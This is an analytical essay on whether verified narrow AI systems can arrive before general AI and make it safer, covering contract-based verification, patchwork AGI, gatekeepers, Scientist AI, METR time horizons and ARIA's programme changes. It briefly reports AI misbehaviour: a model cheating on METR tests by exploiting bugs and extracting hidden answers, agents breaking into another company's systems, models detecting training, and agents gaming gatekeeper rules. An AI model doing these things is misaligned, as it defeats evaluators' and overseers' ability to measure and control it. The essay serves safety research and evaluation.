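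Power grids, aircraft and factory robots are harder to verify because sensors fail and parts wear out, so the guarantee has to include measured failure rates as well as proofs. The most realistic design is probably an unverified neural network with verified controls that limit what it can do. This would give good evidence that a machine stays within its limits, but people would still have to judge from experience whether it does its job well. The guarantee will be weaker in places such as city streets, where the machine has to operate around unpredictable people.

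In biology and social life, verifying an AI's ultimate effects on people seems out of reach for now. One example from Dalrymple and colleagues is a medical AI whose specification is to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatments, relative to a model of the human body. That specification describes what a good doctor does more than it states a property anyone could prove.

Verification can still help with the machines people use in these fields. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The proof would cover how the machine compares sequences with a list, which is an ordinary software problem. Such a proof would be well worth having, but it wouldn't stop someone from making a dangerous sequence that wasn't on the list.

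## Whether verified parts make a safe whole and lead to safe general AI

A proof about a DNA synthesiser or a grid controller covers only that machine. The pathway would run thousands of verified systems at once, many of them affecting each other, and would then rely on them when general AI arrives. For this to work, verified parts must make a safe whole, and that whole must make general AI safer. Neither condition implies the other. For example, verified systems could run a country's infrastructure without an accident and still not help control a general agent.

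### Joining two verified systems

If engineers verify a combined system directly, the number of states they must cover multiplies with each added component. Five components with 1,000 possible states each have 10¹⁵ joint states. Assume-guarantee reasoning, which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli formulated, avoids most of this work. Each component gets a contract that states an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. Engineers then prove that each component meets its guarantee as long as its assumption holds.

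Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, reduce the proof for one component to two statements:

- If the component is in a safe state and its input satisfies the assumption, its next state is safe too.
- If the component is in a safe state, its output satisfies the guarantee.

A component that starts in a safe state therefore stays in one until some input breaks the assumption.

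Each second, the battery controller from the barrier-certificate example halves the grid's deviation from 50 hertz before a new disturbance arrives. Its contract assumes that no disturbance exceeds 0.2 hertz and guarantees that the deviation then stays within 0.5 hertz. The barrier certificate already proves this guarantee.

Suppose all the disturbance comes from a program that trades power for a fleet of parked electric cars. The program buys when the price rises and sells when it falls. For each euro the price moves in one second, its trades shift the grid's frequency by 0.02 hertz in the next. Its contract assumes that the price never moves by more than €10 in a second, and guarantees that the program then never shifts the frequency by more than 0.2 hertz.

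To join the two systems, engineers only have to check that the trader's guarantee implies the controller's assumption. It does, because both limits are 0.2 hertz. The combined system then has its own contract, which guarantees that the frequency stays between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz if the price never moves by more than €10 in a second.

Suppose that during a storm the price moves by €15 a second, always in the same direction. The trader then shifts the frequency by 0.3 hertz each second, which is outside the range the controller assumed. Starting from zero, the deviation grows to 0.3, 0.45 and then 0.525 hertz, so the grid exceeds its limits in the third second. Both proofs are still correct, because under the standard definition of a contract, which *Pacti* (2023) sets out, a component may do anything if its assumption fails.

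The combination can also fail even when every price stays within its limit. If a second company installs an identical trader, both traders still meet their guarantees, but together they can shift the frequency by 0.4 hertz.

| Situation | Largest disturbance per second | Largest deviation one second later, starting from 0.5 hertz |
|---|---|---|
| One trader, price moves by up to €10 | 0.20 hertz | 0.45 hertz |
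| One trader, price moves by up to €12.50 | 0.25 hertz | 0.50 hertz |
| One trader, price moves by up to €15 | 0.30 hertz | 0.55 hertz |
| Two traders, price moves by up to €10 | 0.40 hertz | 0.65 hertz |

A check of the contracts would have caught the second trader in advance, because 0.4 is more than the controller's 0.2. But somebody has to repeat that check whenever a new component joins. A factory owner can insist on it, but in an open power market, perhaps nobody has a complete list of the components.

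The trader affects the frequency, but the frequency can also affect the price, because a falling frequency is a sign of scarce power. Suppose the price moves by €20 a second for every hertz of deviation. At the limit of 0.5 hertz, the price moves by €10 a second without any outside news, and the trader's response takes up 0.2 of the 0.25 hertz that the controller can absorb. Only €2.50 a second of other price movement is safe, compared with €12.50 before. If the price moved by €30 a second for every hertz, the trader would add more to the deviation than the controller removed, and even a tiny disturbance would grow.

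Capucci and Myers handle this sort of interaction for systems that follow differential equations, as much physical machinery does. They use a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number, similar to stored energy, that is zero only at the desired equilibrium. The proof for a component shows that this number falls towards zero unless inputs keep adding to it. Each connection slows the fall, because a component has to absorb what its neighbours send it, and these effects add up. The proof carries over to the combined system only if the number still falls after all of them are counted. In the grid example, the controller removes half of the deviation each second and the trader adds back four tenths, for a net reduction of a tenth per second.

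Assume-guarantee reasoning has been a central tool for checking hardware and software for decades. Capucci and Myers, both funded by ARIA, add one algebra that covers ordinary programs, random processes and physical systems. It also lets engineers prove something about a simplified model and carry the result over to a detailed one, provided the simplified model tracks the detailed one correctly. The rules cover only properties of the form "never enter an unsafe state", so they can't yet be used to prove that a hospital that loses power always gets it back eventually. Capucci and Myers leave practical tools to future work.

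Even if the tools are developed, two difficulties remain. The first is that small risks add up. If each of 1,000 components has a probability of at most 10⁻⁴ of breaking its guarantee, the limit in Dalrymple's sample specification, the chance that at least one does so could be as high as 10%. For 10,000 components, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 100%, which is uninformative. Larger systems therefore need components with much tighter bounds, unless engineers can show that a single broken guarantee does little harm.

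The engineers also have to know about every connection. Two controllers that never exchange a message can still fail together if they run in the same data centre. In Omohundro's example of a stolen key, the shared part of the processor was a connection that no diagram of the system would have included. Verified parts are therefore most likely to make a safe whole inside one engineered product with one owner, such as an aircraft, and least likely to when many firms connect their systems without consulting each other.

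### General ability that nobody set out to build

Combining parts can also produce capabilities that no one has verified. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that together can do what none of them can do alone. They set a demanding threshold for AGI, which must be able to perform any task that humans routinely perform.

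In their example, four agents produce a financial report. The first splits up the request, the second searches for news and company filings, the third extracts revenue and income figures from the filings, and the fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results. Together the agents can do financial analysis, which none of them can do alone.

Contracts between the agents wouldn't prevent this. The third agent's contract might guarantee that it copies every figure correctly, and it could meet that guarantee while the network went from writing reports to running an investment fund. The proofs about each agent would still hold, but they wouldn't cover what the agents now do together.

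Tomašev and colleagues give two reasons to expect such networks. A frontier model is too expensive for most tasks, so customers have a reason to use cheaper specialists. Standard protocols also make it easier for agents to find and hire each other. The transition could be gradual, or sudden if somebody introduces a better orchestrator, the program that divides up the work. It could also happen without an orchestrator, or with people supplying the few skills that the network lacks. But if connecting agents stays expensive, the network will remain sparse and the transition will come later.

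There may be no clear moment when general AI arrives, which complicates a forecast about what comes before it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete and looking for clusters of agents that stay in close contact and begin to work as a unit.

Tests of individual agents could miss a jump in coordination across the whole population. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which better task routing or less noisy messages can trigger such a jump, even though no agent has improved. Agent quality still matters in this model, because crude agents can sustain only a simple division of labour, such as between a coder and a reviewer. This theoretical result shows that such a jump is possible, but not that it is likely.

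The patchwork hypothesis threatens the pathway less if its systems are narrow in training. An agent that can take an open-ended request, divide it up and judge the results is already fairly general, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that the agents in a network may all be copies of one base model. A protein-structure predictor, a weather model and a driverless taxi could not draft a contract by exchanging messages. But if "narrow" refers to output or authority, the hypothesis applies directly, because general models in narrow roles could pool the abilities that each role was supposed to restrict.

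The same team thinks a patchwork might be easier to govern than a single AGI. Regulators can observe payments and messages between agents, but they can't easily inspect what goes on inside one large model. The team proposes four layers of defence: market rules, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The market rules would include deposits that agents forfeit for bad behaviour and automatic halts when activity becomes abnormal.

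How well this works depends on whether the layers fail independently, as the team acknowledges. If each layer misses a tenth of dangerous events and the misses are unrelated, only one event in 10,000 gets past all four. If they all miss the same events, four layers are no better than one. Using copies of one model could make shared misses more likely, because the copies would have the same blind spots and some of them might be doing the monitoring. Safer agents may also be slower and more expensive, and so lose business to less safe ones. A recognised safety certificate that lets its holders charge more might offset this, but Tomašev and colleagues admit that costs and risks are hard to estimate in advance for complex tasks.

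### Whether services would stay separate

Tomašev and colleagues cite Drexler's services model as a precedent, although Drexler was more hopeful about where it leads. He expected services to provide general ability without any general agent. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, agrees that AI services will become superhuman in many ways before any single AI does. But he doubts that these services will stay separate, and expects them to converge on something that resembles one goal-directed agent.

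For example, a company might use different services for pricing, hiring and advertising. Somebody still has to decide whether to spend the next million on staff or on advertisements. A service that makes such decisions well for years, and has the power to carry them out, does the job of a chief executive.

Other critics argue that AI has already developed differently from what Drexler expected. One chatbot now translates, programs and answers medical questions, tasks he expected to be divided among several services. His defenders reply that a single model isn't the same as a single agent, because millions of copies of a chatbot can run at once, each in its own conversation, without sharing a memory or a plan.

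Drexler anticipated several of these objections in his 2019 report. He argued that if somebody discovers a learning method powerful enough to produce an AGI agent, developers can use the same method to produce better services. He also denied that a collection of services amounts to one agent with one goal, even if each service pursues its own goal. He thought developers could prevent services from colluding by giving them different designs and competing roles.

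The reply about learning methods is a good one, because a developer can build a system that has broad ability but doesn't pursue long-term goals. The other replies describe how a careful operator would arrange the services. They don't give a less careful operator a reason to keep the services apart when a single orchestrator with broad authority would save staff and time. If the operator wanted the separation, contracts could make it checkable, for instance with a proof that the pricing service can't send instructions to the hiring service.

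### Hardening what a general AI could attack

Verified systems might also reduce the danger from a general AI that somebody builds on purpose, even one that its developers can't control. One approach strengthens the AI's possible targets without changing the AI itself. Operators would install verified kernels, network software and power-station controls before general AI arrives, and laboratories would use DNA synthesisers that provably block the synthesis of listed pathogens.

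The original guarantee still applies almost in full, because a proof covers every possible input, including those that only a very intelligent attacker would think of. A program verified to discard every message without a valid signature will also discard such messages from a general AI. The specification concerns the kernel or the synthesiser, so nobody needs to specify what the general AI should do.

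It also works against AI systems whose operators don't cooperate. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio warns that models can leak and that others can copy the methods behind them. Someone who runs a leaked model can switch off the software that supervises it, but not the defences that a hospital runs on its own systems.

A general AI could still exploit the usual gaps in such proofs, such as flawed chips and unlisted pathogens, and could also persuade an employee to sign a malicious message. Partial hardening may also achieve little. Verifying nine of a company's ten entry points would prevent about 90% of attacks that pick one at random, but hardly any by an attacker who can try all ten. Some harms, such as slowly misleading the public, have no fixed specification, so there may be no particular machine to harden.

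### Putting a gatekeeper around a general agent

A gatekeeper constrains the general agent's behaviour directly by releasing only actions that provably meet the specification. This guarantee also holds for a general agent as long as the specification concerns the action and not the purpose behind it. Suppose an agent maintains a company's software and the gatekeeper releases only code that provably cannot read customer records. The proof holds whether the agent is narrow or general, and whether or not its intentions are good.

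But people want general agents mostly for work that nobody can specify in advance. A hospital might ask one to cut costs without harming patients. Its engineers can't define "without harming patients", so they instead require approval for payments above €10,000 and forbid changes to drug doses. The agent then cancels 500 maintenance contracts worth €9,000 each. Every cancellation satisfies both rules, but together they remove €4.5 million of maintenance from a hospital that relies on ventilators. The engineers could limit the total value of cancellations, but the agent might then leave nursing posts unfilled, because each new rule covers only a harm that somebody thought of.

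A more promising specification is that the system must always be able to reach a safe state, as in the design where a backup controller can take over. This rule doesn't depend on the task, so it could apply to a general agent as well as a narrow one. It suits machines that can stop, but is less useful once an agent has sent an email or signed a contract.

In an interview, Bengio compares current AI training to rewarding drivers for arriving early while placing speed detectors along the road. The drivers learn where the detectors are and slow down only there. An agent trained for results behind a gatekeeper could likewise learn to cause harm in ways the rules don't cover. A proof has an advantage over speed detectors for the properties that the specification covers, because it leaves no case unchecked.

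When nobody can write the rules formally, a person or an AI has to judge. Tomašev and colleagues discuss automatic contracts between agents, which can confirm that a payment arrived but not that a report is any good. They suggest an AI judge for such cases, but note that people would have to protect it from manipulation. If the judges are human, a capable system could propose more actions than they have time to read.

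### Scientist AI, a judge without goals

Bengio wants the judge to be an AI that only predicts, a design he calls Scientist AI. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm and have no stake in the answer. In June 2025 he launched a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it, according to TIME's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*. LawZero started with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*.

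*AI Safety* (2026) presents Scientist AI as one control among several and gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose the predictor puts the chance of serious harm at 1% if the agent does nothing and 3% if it installs the patch. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that compares the logarithms of these odds. Installing the patch roughly triples the odds of harm, so the logarithms differ by about 1.1. The guardrail would block the patch if its threshold were 0.7, which allows the odds to double.

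This still partly works without a fixed specification. In the original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the predictor estimates the chance that an action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a policy. For the hospital, it could consider several meanings of "harming patients" without anyone having to choose between them. The drawback is that the system is more cautious. If an action has a 2% chance of violating each of ten interpretations, the chance that it violates at least one is between 2% and 20%, depending on how much they overlap.

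A simple program can't check an estimate like this as it could a proof, so people would have to trust the predictor. Bengio and colleagues try to justify that trust by how the predictor is trained. Its training data separate facts from claims. A measurement counts as a fact, while a newspaper's statement becomes "this newspaper claimed X", so the predictor can learn why people write things without adopting their goals. The developers also never reward it for what happens after people use its answers. Training a chatbot on user approval encourages flattery, whereas this predictor would be trained only to explain a fixed set of data.

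Bengio and colleagues then prove a bound on the chance that training goes wrong:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

A predictor is dangerous if it would raise the risk of a given serious harm above a set level even with the guardrail in place. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training begins, in any group of possible predictors that score equally well in training. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most R times C. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, that bound would be one in a million. If C were a billion instead, it would be 100%.

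The paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm requires coordinated errors. Suppose a harmful plan needs the predictor to underestimate the danger on 20 separate questions. A predictor that errs at random on a tenth of questions would make all 20 errors with a probability of 10⁻²⁰. The paper also argues that C should be small because nothing in training rewards such coordination, though it could still arise through an accidental correlation. The theorem assumes a limit on C but doesn't prove one. The paper gives requirements, but no finished algorithm, for the step that separates facts from claims, so nobody can yet measure C or R for a complete Scientist AI.

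The coordination argument is plausible for deliberate deception but much weaker for mistakes. If the data lead even a perfect predictor to underrate some danger, one false belief could produce all 20 errors. Bengio and colleagues exclude this case, along with misuse, hostile questions and the safety of agents built around the predictor. Their guarantee covers a single predictor, and they leave open whether it holds when several interact. This is the composition problem again, but here no one knows how to write the contract.

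LawZero's published results so far are mostly theoretical. Only one of the three papers on its research page is experimental, and it doesn't test the guardrail. It found that language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. Developers use one of the two disturbances during training, so the paper discusses whether a model might tell that it is being trained. This ability would be a problem for any method that relies on a model behaving the same way in training and in use.

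Bengio's confidence has grown, but so has his sense of urgency. In January he told Fortune (2026) that he was "very confident" that people could build AI without hidden goals. By autumn he feared things could go wrong sooner than he had thought, partly because of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company's systems. He told CBS News that LawZero had turned to shorter-term goals. It now wants to show that a different kind of training can produce systems that don't cheat to earn their rewards.

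Scientist AI also fits awkwardly into a narrow-first pathway, because developers would have to build something close to general AI to supervise general AI. TRT World reports that Bengio believes the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, and that he hopes to persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at frontier scale. The guardrail would need general knowledge to predict the consequences of anything a general agent might do. It would still be narrow in its authority and in its output, which would consist only of probabilities.

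### Safer, or only later

Verified narrow systems could delay general AI by meeting some of the demand for it, but they could also speed up its development. Tools that make verification easier would let general models train on automatically checked problems in more domains, as AlphaProof did in mathematics. Because the pathway may not delay general AI, delay would be a poor reason to choose it.

Hardened infrastructure is the main reason to think the pathway makes general AI safer, because its guarantees are the only ones here that apply to an AI outside its developers' control. A gatekeeper adds protection where people can state what an action must not do. Scientist AI might eventually cover some of the remaining cases, but so far it is supported only by an argument whose assumptions nobody has tested on a working system.

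Ngo's last criticism of the services model applies to the whole pathway. He argues that even if the model correctly describes the first stage of AI development, it may be less accurate for the period when AI becomes dangerous. Engineers would learn a great deal about grids from years of safe operation by grid controllers, but very little about how to specify the job of an agent that advises a government. How much the pathway helps therefore depends heavily on which narrow systems come first. If a dangerous general AI appeared next year, a verified hospital network would still protect patients from some of its attacks, but a verified weather forecaster would do nothing to stop it.

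## Whether verified narrow systems can arrive first

A verified hospital network can protect patients from a dangerous general AI only if engineers install it before that AI appears. The pathway's fourth assumption, that there is time, therefore holds only if verified narrow systems reach large-scale use before somebody builds general AI. Both dates are very uncertain, so forecasters can at best estimate the chance that the narrow systems come first.

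### A race between two uncertain dates

In the simplest model, each event arrives at a constant yearly rate for as long as it hasn't happened yet. If n is the rate for the narrow systems and g the rate for general AI, the odds that the narrow systems arrive next are always n to g, which gives

P(narrow systems first) = n / (n + g)

The median wait for an event with a constant rate is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by that rate. Suppose the median wait is 10 years for the narrow systems and 6 years for general AI. The rates are then 0.0693 and 0.1155 a year, and the narrow systems come first with a probability of 37.5%. The probability is this high even though their median date is four years later, because either event could easily happen long before or after its median.

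These medians are only examples, but they are based on existing estimates. In 2024 Dalrymple assumed that the research and development behind his plan would take 10 years if ARIA's programme succeeded, and that most people thought it would take 30. Forecasters on Metaculus expect to wait roughly six years for the first general AI system.

AI progress could speed up either side of the race, or both:

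| What speeds up | Median wait for narrow systems | Median wait for general AI | Chance that narrow systems come first | Average lead if they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 years | 6 years | 37.5% | 8.7 years |
| Both, by a factor of two | 5 years | 3 years | 37.5% | 4.3 years |
| Only general AI, by a factor of two | 10 years | 3 years | 23% | 4.3 years |
| Only narrow systems, by a factor of two | 5 years | 6 years | 55% | 8.7 years |

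If verified narrow systems and general AI are both developed twice as fast, the chance that the narrow systems arrive first stays the same, but their lead is halved. Regulators and operators need some of that lead to learn how to use the narrow systems. If they need at least three years, doubling the speed lowers the chance that they have enough time from 27% to 19%.

An equal speed-up is probably optimistic, though. AI can write proofs and software, but it can't do much to speed up a regulator's approval of a new grid controller. Suppose four of the ten years are technical work and the other six are approval and installation. If AI doubles the speed of all technical work, the narrow systems take eight years and general AI takes three, so the narrow systems come first only 27% of the time.

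Constant rates also make the dates more uncertain than many forecasters would accept. If each rate instead grows in proportion to elapsed time, the same medians of 10 and 6 years give the narrow systems a 26% chance of arriving first. Their later median matters more in this case because very early arrivals are less likely.

### If cheap verification depends on general models

The model treats the two dates as independent, but verification may become cheap only when general models can do most of it. If that takes a model that already counts as general AI, narrow systems that depend on cheap verification can't come first. If a weaker model is enough, those systems would have to be verified after that model arrives and before general AI does.

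Suppose the median wait for a model that can do most proof work is two years. That model then has a 75% chance of arriving before general AI. In the other 25% of cases, general AI arrives first and can do the proof work itself. Suppose also that, once the weaker model arrives, wide deployment of verified systems takes another four years at the median. If the weaker model comes first, these narrow systems have a 60% chance of being widely deployed before general AI arrives. Their overall chance is therefore 45%, higher than the original 37.5%.

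But a model that good at proofs would also be a sign that general AI was close. If its arrival cut the remaining median wait for general AI from six years to three, the narrow systems would arrive first in the second stage only 43% of the time, and their overall chance of arriving first would be 32%. Easier verification therefore helps the pathway only if general AI arrives long enough afterward.

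### METR's time horizons

Many forecasts of general AI rely on measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes in half of its attempts.

To calculate a model's time horizon, METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs the model on each task six times, fits a curve to its success rate by task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon doesn't show how long a model can work unattended, or that it succeeds half the time on every task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion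 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of similar length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. METR later re-estimated the trend with more tasks and newer models. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on that update, puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months. At that rate the horizon grows roughly tenfold a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the seven-month rate.

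By early 2026 the tests were nearly too easy to measure the best models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR could hardly determine the upper limit of its ability. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of its 228 tasks were that long.

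Cheating made the next measurement even less certain. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* (2026) reports that the estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and that METR considered none of these figures reliable.

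A more basic problem is that the tasks don't resemble most jobs. They are self-contained, have clear instructions and can be scored by a computer. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark is almost no help in judging whether AI will replace large numbers of workers, partly because the tasks are so unlike real jobs and partly because METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. METR agrees with much of the first criticism. It advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or a freelancer, since someone who already knew the project would be faster. But Witkin's conclusion is too strong. Models have gone from four-minute tasks to 12-hour ones in three years, which is a large improvement even if nobody can say exactly how much of an accountant's job they could now do.

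METR has since tried to measure what the old tasks left out. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse when a task required judgement. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

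This weakness matters to the race because general AI requires judgement, while a proof checker gives automatic feedback, the kind models learn from fastest. If the difference lasts, proof-writing models could arrive well before general AI, which is the order the pathway depends on.

### Progress inside the companies

Companies' records of their own work avoid some of these problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often its agents completed real research tasks without help. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

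Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. The gap is large, since a 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests a time horizon of about three hours at most, while METR measured at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the spring.

But if horizons double every four months, progress would close a gap between 3 and 16 hours in only about ten months. The growth rate matters more for the date of general AI, and the evidence on it is mixed. Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, the horizon for OpenAI's real tasks grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Yet by October the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. So at a success rate below 80%,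 the length of task they could handle had more than doubled in about seven months. Agents may be getting better at long tasks much faster than they are becoming reliable.

AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed an 11-week investigation inside the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports the assessment's main finding that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The scores include those of three unreleased models. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause.

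Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the cause. The rise in scores is easier to accept, although it concerns only benchmarks and a single company. Anthropic employees also told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which is hard to reconcile with a twofold speed-up unless something else was limiting research or their estimate was too high.

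Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and says that the assessment led many people to shorten their forecasts. He allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. In the race model, if this acceleration halved the wait for general AI without helping the narrow systems, their chance of arriving first would drop from 37.5% to 23%.

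### Why the medians run from the late 2020s to 2050

The forecasts made in 2026 differ by more than 20 years, and part of the difference comes from what they predict.

| Source | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, list of questions (July 2026) | First weakly general AI, by the four tests described earlier | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, list of questions (July 2026) | First general AI system, which must also pass a long adversarial Turing test and assemble a model car | October 2032 |
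| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 |

The last two rows come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), by the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed its panel in April and May. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Because the institute's definition includes the word "every", the date depends on whichever occupation AI masters last. A system could do the work of nearly all accountants and programmers for a decade and still fall short of the definition because it was a mediocre negotiator.

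The experts' median date of 2050 also makes AGI sound closer than they predicted, because it assumes that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. Their median probability for that was 80%, so they gave AGI roughly a 40% chance (half of 80%) by 2050.

Of these dates, Metaculus' October 2032 is probably the best match for general AI as the term is used here, although Metaculus' definition also includes a physical task.

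Much of the remaining disagreement is about how far to trust a trend. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, draws heavily on METR's time horizons. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) put the doubling time of these horizons at 4 to 4.5 months. Naam writes that the group's recent updates still project a singularity fairly soon.

Such dates are sensitive to the starting horizon and to the horizon that general AI is assumed to need. An optimist about AI progress might start from METR's 16 hours in May 2026 and assume that general AI needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year, which takes seven doublings. A more sceptical forecaster might start from three hours in October 2026, to match OpenAI's real tasks, and require ten working years, which takes nearly 13 doublings.

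| Starting point and requirement | Doubling every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, needs one working year | 2028 | 2030 | 2033 |
| 3 hours, needs ten working years | 2031 | 2034 | 2039 |

Even the most sceptical entry gives a date 11 years before the experts' median. The second row would reach 2050 only if the doubling time were about 22 months, far longer than METR has measured. Someone who expects general AI in 2050 therefore probably thinks that the trend will stall, or that longer horizons on computer tasks won't turn into the judgement and social skill that many jobs require. METR's November results give that view some support. But the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, and its survey predates GPT-6 Astra and the assessment of Anthropic.

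The chance that the narrow systems arrive first depends heavily on the date assumed for general AI. If the median wait for the narrow systems is ten years, that chance is about 17% when the median wait for general AI is two years, and 71% when it is 24 years.

### ARIA cancels its machine-learning programme

The clearest test of the timing assumption so far came from Safeguarded AI. ARIA had set aside £18 million for the programme's machine-learning part and planned to give it all to one non-profit. The winner would have fine-tuned frontier models for each step of Dalrymple's workflow, from drafting world models to training controllers. Up to five teams had received funding to spend three and a half months writing full proposals.

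ARIA cancelled the competition in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple gave his reasons in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He said every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he had expected, and METR's measurements showed the same. He stressed that he was responding to a trend across the last four or five models, not to one unusually good release. A dedicated team now seemed much less valuable to him, because he expected many of the abilities it would develop to "come online soon by default".

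Dalrymple hadn't at first considered stopping. He told two colleagues that he would probably select no team, and ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed.

ARIA then changed the applications part too, dropping a planned call for projects that would control physical systems such as power grids, though it let existing projects finish. The team on one of these had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. According to ARIA's programme page, the original aim was to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service. That aim rested partly on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk models openly available, which ARIA considers falsified.

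When the revised thesis came out in May 2026, Nora Ammann had taken over as director and Dalrymple had become an adviser. Ammann moved the £18 million to tools that help AI agents write and check proofs, and chose cybersecurity as the first application. One reason she gave was that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely.

The tools are meant for much larger proofs than people write today. Ammann wants a database that many agents can work on in parallel and that accepts a theorem only with a valid proof. Dalrymple had already suggested a first demonstration, a formally verified firewall for connections that power grids and water systems once ran over dedicated wires. Moving these connections to the open internet exposed the systems to attack. He preferred information technology partly because feedback is faster there, and he thought the programme now had to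 make a difference sooner.

Under ARIA's current call for proposals, teams build security-critical software with AI's help and provide machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. They work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team attacks each system. ARIA expects to fund only a small number of these projects.

Ammann wants the programme to produce an open-source toolkit and credible demonstrations on important systems before it ends in late 2027. Dalrymple said on a podcast, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), that the work on world models was on schedule to produce some useful tools by then, including for power grids and supply chains, but that the results so far were mostly theory and outsiders had nothing to try yet. A new proof assistant called Kolm was at a very early stage. Ammann expects the most important applications to come from other people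 after the programme ends, so even complete success in 2027 wouldn't mean large-scale use.

### Did general models win the race?

On one reading, the episode refutes narrow-first development. ARIA planned a specialised effort but abandoned it before choosing a team because general models were improving so quickly. Dalrymple's view of the timing supports this reading. In 2022 he estimated that an earlier version of the plan would take 5 to 10 years, while one critic, Connor Leahy, thought 30 to 60 more likely. Dalrymple now thinks even 2027 to 2032 is too late for the original strategy, because the method would have to be ready already to prevent anyone from deploying an extremely dangerous superintelligence.

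The cancelled work started from frontier models, however, so it was never narrow in training. ARIA decided against paying to specialise those models, since their successors might have the same skills anyway. OpenAI's specialised programming system similarly lost its advantage to a newer general model. Both cases are evidence against building specialised AI to do the verifying, but neither shows that the systems it verifies will arrive too late.

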